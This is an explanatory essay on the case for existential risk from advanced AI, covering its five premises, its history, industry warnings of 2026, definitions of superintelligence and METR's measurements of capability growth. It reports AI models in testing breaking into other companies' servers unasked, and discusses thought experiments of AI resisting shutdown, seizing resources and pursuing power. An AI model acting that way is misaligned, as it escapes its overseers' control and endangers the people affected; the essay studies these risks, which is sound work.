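# The case for existential risk from advanced AI: superhuman ability, loss of control and the speed of progress

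## What the argument says and where it came from

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently deprive people of power over their own future. The argument for taking it seriously is that AI systems could act outside anyone's control, because several companies are trying to build machines that out-think people and have no reliable way to determine what goals those machines will pursue. People might then be unable to undo a mistake. Mathematicians were already making parts of this argument in the 1950s. For decades it circulated mainly among specialists and science fiction readers. By September 2026, senior researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, were publicly making it about their own work.

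### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. For a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the text that comes next. Nobody chooses the numbers by hand. They start out random, and a training program gives the model a piece of text, measures how far its prediction was from the real continuation, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the error smaller. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, developers reward the model for good answers or finished tasks.

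*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, an inventory by the small research group AI Impacts, contrasts AI development with that of most technology, which people have developed by first understanding the relevant mechanism. AI developers select models for their behaviour. They do not write in an aim that the model must obey, and they have no blueprint that shows how it reaches its answers.

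An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line, to complete a task. Ordinary software connects the model to the tools. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The model writes a command to open a file, and the software runs it and returns the contents. The model then writes an edit, and the software runs the tests and returns any failures. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the time runs out. An agent's mistake can take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's takes effect only if a person acts on it.

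### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its own future. In the second case, called disempowerment, people survive but no longer decide what happens to them collectively. This need not involve violence or even hardship. Gorillas in a well-run reserve are in roughly this position, since humans decide whether the reserve lasts.

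Both outcomes differ from ordinary disasters, even enormous ones, because they are permanent. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, but the survivors kept governing themselves and eventually rebuilt the population. Some alarming AI scenarios would also be recoverable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to something people could not recover from.

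Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, sorts doomsday scenarios into those where AI escapes human control and those where a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon. Real events illustrate both on a far smaller scale. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. This was misuse, because people chose the targets. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The existential argument is about events like the Hugging Face break-in, but with far more capable systems. The line between the two categories can blur, and Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in OpenAI's test. The distinction still matters because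 the remedies differ. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that whether criminals can misuse a model depends on the safeguards around it. Keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

### The five premises

Writers build the argument in different ways, but most versions rest on five claims.

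1. People can build AI that is far better than they are at reasoning, planning and strategy, and companies are trying to build it.
2. People will not be able to understand or check this AI well enough.
3. Some of these systems will have aims that nobody intended, and most such aims favour gaining power.
4. The systems will receive, or will take, the means to act in the world. These include access to critical infrastructure, meaning the systems whose failure would quickly endanger many people, such as power, water, communications, finance, health care and military command.
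5. The resulting loss of control could be permanent.

If all five premises hold, then building such AI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe. None of them requires a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. The academic literature is muddled on this point. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that a considerable share of them tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state. A chess program can beat its owner without any of those, and the five premises require only that kind of competence over a much wider field.

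Leading AI companies say their goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and hardly anyone disputes that they are trying to build it. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of the danger for many years, starts from this goal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he realised in mid-2023, after early results in training models to reason, that people now living would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The dispute over premise 1 is about whether present methods will produce such machines, and how soon.

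Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "enough". Airline passengers do not understand jet engines, but engineers do, and inspectors know which tests predict a failure. No one yet understands AI models as well as engineers understand jet engines. According to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. AI Impacts fairly objects that poor understanding makes unwanted results more likely but does not indicate how large they will be. A poorly understood system might fail often but harmlessly. Premise 2 therefore gives the argument's conclusion little support without the premises that follow it.

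For premise 3, an AI has an aim if its actions keep steering towards some outcome and adjust when something gets in the way. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour in training, so developers may not get the aim they intended. The link to power comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the Washington think tank Brookings retells in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). A superintelligent system given the task of making paper clips takes over resources from every other activity, since more resources mean more paper clips, and resists people who try to stop it, since a stopped machine makes none. Staying in operation and gaining resources would serve almost any other aim as well, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on reasoning of this kind. Brookings replies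 that AI systems are tools that do what people tell them. But it also grants that a badly specified task could make a superintelligent tool extremely dangerous, so its reply does little to reduce the practical worry.

Premise 4 covers two routes. People may hand decisions over because the AI makes better ones, or a system may gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give it. AI Impacts lists both, but also offers evidence against them, which is that people own plenty of software that far outperforms them and it has not disempowered them. The handover route hardly needs premise 3, because if AI systems make most of the decisions, people could lose control of the future even if no system set out to gain power.

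People normally end an accident by switching something off and repairing the damage. Premise 5, which concerns permanence, is that this may not work against a system that plans better than they do and already controls what they would need. Its supporters often draw a comparison with other animals. Humans came to dominate other species mainly through superior cognitive abilities, so a more able "species" might come to dominate humans. The comparison is loose, because it depends on which abilities bring power. Insects thrive everywhere without much intelligence, as AI Impacts notes, and calculators are better than any human at arithmetic but have no power over people. Still, the premise is worded with "could", which makes it harder to rule out than a prediction would be.

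The five premises are not independent. The more capable a system is, the harder it is to check, and the more people gain by giving it access. Someone who fully accepts premise 1 therefore has some reason to be less confident in rejecting premise 2 or 4. But solid progress on understanding AI would weaken premise 3 as well, because developers who could detect an unintended aim could train it away or decline to release the system.

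### The speed argument

The argument also includes a claim about timing, which is that all this may happen before safeguards are in place. In AI Impacts' version, advances in AI produce rapid change, which weakens everything people do to stay safe, such as reviewing new systems, responding to problems, changing course and negotiating with one another. If change is fast enough, those efforts have almost no effect. "Speed" here can refer to several things. AI systems act faster than the people they replace, developers bring out new systems faster than happened with earlier technologies of similar importance, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, and society may have to change faster than it ever has.

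The problem with this reasoning is that it would seem to count against many technologies, most of which did not threaten anyone's existence. If anything sets AI apart, it is that AI could do the research that produces better AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, rests on this point. It describes "a real risk" that automated research will push AI abilities beyond people's capacity to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the process down.

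### From Turing to the 2023 statement

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually take control from humans. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. Veiga recounts both warnings, which together contain early versions of premises 3 and 5. I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement in 1965, writing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without a machine that clearly fitted the description.

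Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the parts of the argument and brought the paper-clip example to a wide readership. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, distinguished misuse from loss of control. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

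After ChatGPT's release, two nonprofits made public appeals in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in the training of the largest AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed the statement, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field by MIRI's account, also signed.

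The sentence gives no mechanism and does not distinguish misuse from loss of control, so signing it is not evidence that someone accepts all five premises. Its brevity probably helped it spread. Bareis and colleagues record that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September. Brookings found that by the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, policymakers had turned their attention away from existential risk.

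### The warnings of September 2026

People inside the industry revived the subject. During the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers or got around their security. On 6 September Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In a commentary of the same title, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as expecting AI to be improving itself within a few years and as promising that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary. Two days later Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's figure that its agents were now doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did.

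Also on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

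Resignations of this kind had happened before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that this time people still working at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on getting AI to pursue what its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. The next day President Trump played down the need for government checks but accepted some regulation.

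VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported the critics' explanation for such warnings, which is that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. That explanation fits a chief executive better than it fits someone who has just quit the industry, and the two reporters had heard the same fears privately from dozens of employees over several months. The reporters also called the warnings vague and impossible to validate, and stressed that nobody was describing an imminent threat. The episode is good evidence that people who see unreleased models are sincerely afraid, but weaker evidence that they are right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers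 worse, but asked why the company then winning the race should be trusted to set its speed.

### Who holds the view and who rejects it

Supporters now include Hinton and Bengio, as well as the chief scientist of OpenAI, the head of Anthropic and many of the two companies' employees, though they differ greatly in how likely they think the catastrophe is. MIRI, among the most pessimistic, expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Critics object on different grounds. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence and that general intelligence would take years, maybe decades. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, reportedly compared the worry in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Brookings accepted in 2025 that the alignment problem was real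 but thought it remote, because there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents coming close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. OpenAI's reports a year later have made that claim out of date. More political critics argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from present harms, such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies. This objection is about priorities and could be sound even if all five premises were true. Bareis and colleagues share much of that outlook and judged the claims in the 81 papers they reviewed bold and often unsubstantiated. However, they searched for those papers in September 2024 and left out the books and online essays where, as they acknowledge, most of the debate takes place, so their verdict covers neither the argument's best-known statements nor the incidents of 2026.

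## What it would mean for AI to surpass human intelligence

The first premise of the argument is that people can build AI that is far better than they are at reasoning, planning and strategy. Machines already beat everyone at arithmetic, chess and remembering telephone numbers, so the premise depends on which abilities count and who the machine has to beat.

### Definitions

I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined such a machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever" at all intellectual activities. The word "all" makes this very demanding, since a machine that surpassed everyone at planning and argument but wrote dull poetry would not qualify. The comparison is more lenient, because it is with one person at a time, and a machine that beat every individual might still lose to a well-run laboratory. The more common term today is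 superintelligence, which means an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds not only the best humans but also human organisations, though at nearly all intellectual work rather than all of it.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence does thinking that people in practice cannot do at all, even if it is no faster than they are. Speed and numbers help most with work that divides into parts or mainly needs patience, and less with a problem that needs an idea nobody in the group would ever have.

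There are physical reasons to doubt that the human brain is the upper limit on intelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second. This ratio of roughly ten million to one is a poor guide to how much faster an AI would think, because a model needs a vast number of chip operations to produce a single word.

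*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" in a way that combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works at an estimated 10 to 100 times human speed. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, though Amodei acknowledges that they may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

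Carlsmith, a philosopher, set a lower bar, with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of an objective, using a model of the world, meaning some internal representation of what would follow from what.
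- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

### Which of these the argument needs

A system that could hack, persuade and plan better than anyone alive would be dangerous even if it were worse than people at other tasks, so the argument for existential risk doesn't require AI to surpass humans at nearly everything. Carlsmith's three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) come closest to the minimum it does require. Advanced capability makes a system formidable if it tries to gain power. The other two give it a reason to try, because a system must predict the results of its actions to find that more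 resources would help.

Carlsmith deliberately sets a low threshold. He says it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he doubts that any single threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. A system could have all three properties and still lose to organised human opposition. The fifth premise, that people could lose control permanently, therefore requires more capable systems, closer to superintelligence. If people hand over decisions voluntarily, however, the systems need only the first property.

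All of these definitions put more weight on reasoning and planning than on knowledge. Knowledge is the easiest advantage to share, since anyone with an internet connection can look up most of what a model has learned, and facts do nothing by themselves. Reasoning produces answers that nobody has written down. Planning turns those answers into actions and changes the actions when someone interferes, which matters a great deal if that person is trying to regain control. Carlsmith does not count a language model as a planner just because it can write a good business plan on request, since it is not using the plan to choose its own actions. That exclusion is less reassuring than it was in 2021, because the software around an AI agent can now feed a model's plan back to it as a list of things to do.

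### Four hard cases

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person. Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it chooses moves by working out where they lead. Planning is the only one of his three properties that it has, since winning at chess doesn't give anyone much power and the program models only the board.

If the standard for surpassing human intelligence is the cleverest single person, many companies met it long ago. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual can do, and it plans years ahead and understands the value of power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* treats this as a gap in the case for existential risk, because the case then has to explain why companies have not already taken over. Carlsmith answers that companies consist of people, whose abilities limit how well a company can think and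 whose values keep its aims more or less human. Employees can also refuse an order, resign or talk to the press. None of these limits would apply to a company staffed entirely by AI. I. J. Good's comparison with individuals does not account for companies. Bostrom's definition, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, does, because it requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing thinking system, including companies.

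AI Impacts argues that an advanced AI competes with people who have the best available technology, including other AI systems. A machine that beats a lone mathematician does not have much of an advantage if the mathematician can use the same machine. This is a reasonable way to set a higher standard for superhuman ability, but it assumes that the software does what its user wants. If the software has unintended aims, the user can't rely on it, and the comparison fails in the case that matters most. The comparison also becomes less useful as the person does less of the work, because a person who only types a request adds nothing to what the software can do alone.

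Many copies of one competent agent might achieve more together than one could alone. But they have the same training and presumably the same blind spots, so they could all get stuck in the same place. According to AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*, OpenAI spent more than $40 million in September 2026 running some 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Whether this could happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the best-known list of unsolved questions in mathematics. If every agent ran the whole time, they did about a century of continuous work in under four days, for around $4,000 each. Carlsmith's definition allows advanced capability to come from many smaller systems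 working together, so a group like this would qualify if it did as well in a field that brings real power.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of superhuman ability, partly because computers can check the results. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can verify every step. A proof that passes is correct even if no person follows it, as long as the code states the intended theorem.

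In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. Roughly, the conjecture says that if a reasonably simple expression built from many on-off switches varies in value at all, at least one switch must have a noticeable effect when flipped. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum computer on most inputs by reading the most influential bit of the data, then the next, until the rest hardly matters. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August studied the proof and wrote a shorter exposition.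 In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years. If so, the result is evidence of speed more than of a new quality of thought.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out, is more ambiguous, because human guidance still mattered. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an article by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's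 months of guiding Claude with the more than 370 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' summary of his account in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

One of the October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, looks more like a difference in quality. The conjecture is a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found a completely new and bizarre construction in this one. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness". But Moshkovitz, one of the people best placed to understand the proof, also wrote that the citations were often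 irrelevant and that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

Physics shows a similar unevenness. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Several other answers were first marked wrong, but in each case the experts found errors in their own solutions. The model still solved 46 without internet access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature. These were "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher adapts a known method to a new case. Each agent attempted the set only once.

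Some of the errors were surprisingly basic. Two weaker models applied formulas from a paper about five dimensions to a problem set in four. They had the right knowledge but did not reason about whether it applied. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once took its starting data from a published paper although the question specified different data. Even Astra, when offline, rejected two solvable problems as impossible. *PHYRD* (2026), another test built from physics research, also found errors in the structure of the theory and missing steps in the argument, as well as slips in algebra.

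By October, AI agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues offer an explanation from their own experience, which they say they cannot quantify. Calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking, and current agents are poor at choosing questions. When a problem proves too hard, they are also bad at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting.

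AI systems do not meet I. J. Good's definition. They meet parts of Amodei's description, such as proving unsolved theorems and working for days in large numbers, but these results do not show a model that outclasses Nobel Prize winners across most fields. The proofs alone do not establish Carlsmith's advanced capability either, because research mathematics gives mathematicians little direct power. The proofs do remove one objection to the first premise, that systems trained on human writing could only rearrange what people had already worked out.

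### The second-species argument

People expect greater intelligence to bring control mostly because of a comparison with other animals. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents the argument that humans dominate other species mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating, and that any "species" with superior abilities, which AI would in effect be, would dominate humans in the same way.

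The first step is weaker than it looks, because greater intelligence does not seem to bring greater control at every level. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Something changed with humans in particular, and there may be no second change of that kind at levels of intelligence above ours.

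Grace and Young report that culture is a popular explanation for how humans became powerful. A single person without education or tools might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People gained power by storing what they learned and passing it on, so individual intelligence may explain little of it. This is a good objection to the argument as its supporters usually state it, but it is less reassuring than it seems. AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of human culture. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. If human power comes from culture and cooperation, AI systems may be better placed to gain it than an animal that was only clever.

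Another objection to the second step is that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. But the colonisers were not more intelligent than the people they ruled, and often depended on their labour. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not depend on human labour. Colonial rule also deprived people of power over their own future while it lasted.

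Carlsmith thinks another difference between the two cases matters more. Chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, but people choose how to train AI systems and what to let them do. Because people have this advantage, the comparison with chimpanzees can't support the argument on its own. It does give a reason to be cautious about creating something more capable than oneself. But whether such an AI would be hostile or obedient depends on how well its makers can shape it, and what happened to chimpanzees isn't evidence about that.

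### Intelligence is not one quantity

Many critics think the idea of surpassing human intelligence is confused, because people have many separate abilities and there is no single scale on which a machine could pass them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the related complaint that Bostrom's book barely discusses what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through an argument, readers may not notice. A writer could show that machines are getting better at tests, then conclude that they will be better at getting their way in the world.

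Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but denies that this rules out comparisons. Houses differ in many ways too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Readers who dislike the word "intelligence" can replace it with a list of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating. The reply works, but without a single scale, supporters have to make their case for each ability separately, and success at one task is only weak evidence about the others.

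The proofs of 2026 illustrate the problem. A system can use a proof checker to find out immediately and reliably whether an attempt has worked, so it can try thousands of times. Breaking into a computer is similar, since the intruder either gets in or does not. In political strategy, however, results take months or years, nobody can rerun the election, and it is often unclear which decision made the difference. It would be natural for AI to become superhuman at hacking well before it becomes superhuman at politics, and it may never become superhuman at politics. Such an uneven system could still be very dangerous, but it would also have weaknesses for people to exploit.

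### Problems that thinking cannot solve alone

Even a perfect reasoner would run into limits. Testing whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign they can trust. Some discoveries depend on luck, and others on data that nobody has collected. On some tasks, people may already be close to the best possible result. AI Impacts gives the examples of noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful person, and forks, which even a far cleverer designer would not make many times better because most of the benefit comes from having a handle with prongs on the end.

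It is hard to guess how much room for improvement remains, as the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers) shows. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of two square grids multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that reduces this factor to seven. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two OpenAI proofs that together show that the best possible factor for very large grids is about 4.8. Many experts had been confident that it was four. The AI system found room for improvement and then proved that there was no more, so no future machine, however intelligent, will beat that limit.

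Supporters of the existential argument can accept all this. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, by choosing informative ones and learning more from each result, even though it can't replace experiments entirely. AI systems could also run many experiments at once through automated laboratories. More importantly, an AI system could win a struggle for control without reaching any theoretical limit, as long as it did better than the people opposing it, who face the same slow experiments and missing data. Hacking and much of persuasion also involve very little waiting for physical processes.

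The objection is stronger when applied to resources. People start with money, territory, armies and legal authority, all of which help in a contest. AI Impacts points out that the usual argument assumes an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh everything else, and sees no good reason for assuming it. Many clever people in history have lost to less clever people with more soldiers. A system that starts with nothing has to earn resources, steal them or persuade people to hand them over, all of which takes time, and somebody might notice while it is happening.

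## How fast AI abilities have grown

The proofs and physics results of 2026 show what AI systems can do now. Any estimate of how soon they might reach the abilities assumed in the argument for existential risk depends on how fast they have improved. This is hard to measure because ability has no natural unit. Researchers mostly use one of three substitutes: a model's score on a fixed exam, the length of the tasks it can finish, or an index that combines many tests into one number.

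### METR's time horizon

The most quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task.

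An agent then attempts every task six times. Software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1. It then succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

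A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first estimate. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so they resemble a freelancer on the first day more than an employee who knows the project.

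### The trend, and where the measurements give out

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, or a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

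The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 estimates. The last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
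| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

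Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the time horizon within a year. If a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, doubles every seven months, it grows in a year to about 52 hours, a little over one working week. If it doubles every four months, it grows to 128 hours, or about three working weeks. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows to about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

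METR has had trouble finding out which of these is happening because its tasks have become too easy for the best models. When a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed only half the time is beyond the range of the data. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

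In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, though progress looked roughly on trend. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" better than an earlier Claude model on tasks with checkable results, relying mainly on one demanding test and on information from Anthropic. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

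### How solid the trend is

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error barely changes the growth rate as long as it affects all tasks equally. The growth rate would be affected if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

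The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. This made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster, although no model had changed.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so METR's chart probably exaggerates their progress in those years. This can't explain the growth that followed, because Fithian found that difficulty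 rises steadily with length for longer tasks. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon went from one hour to about twelve in a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The last figure has a wide uncertainty range, so the actual growth could have been considerably lower or higher.

### Exams that run out

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time got 8 percent right. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 got 74.2 percent with the help of tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With tools such as web search, the test measures what a model can find as well as what it knows.

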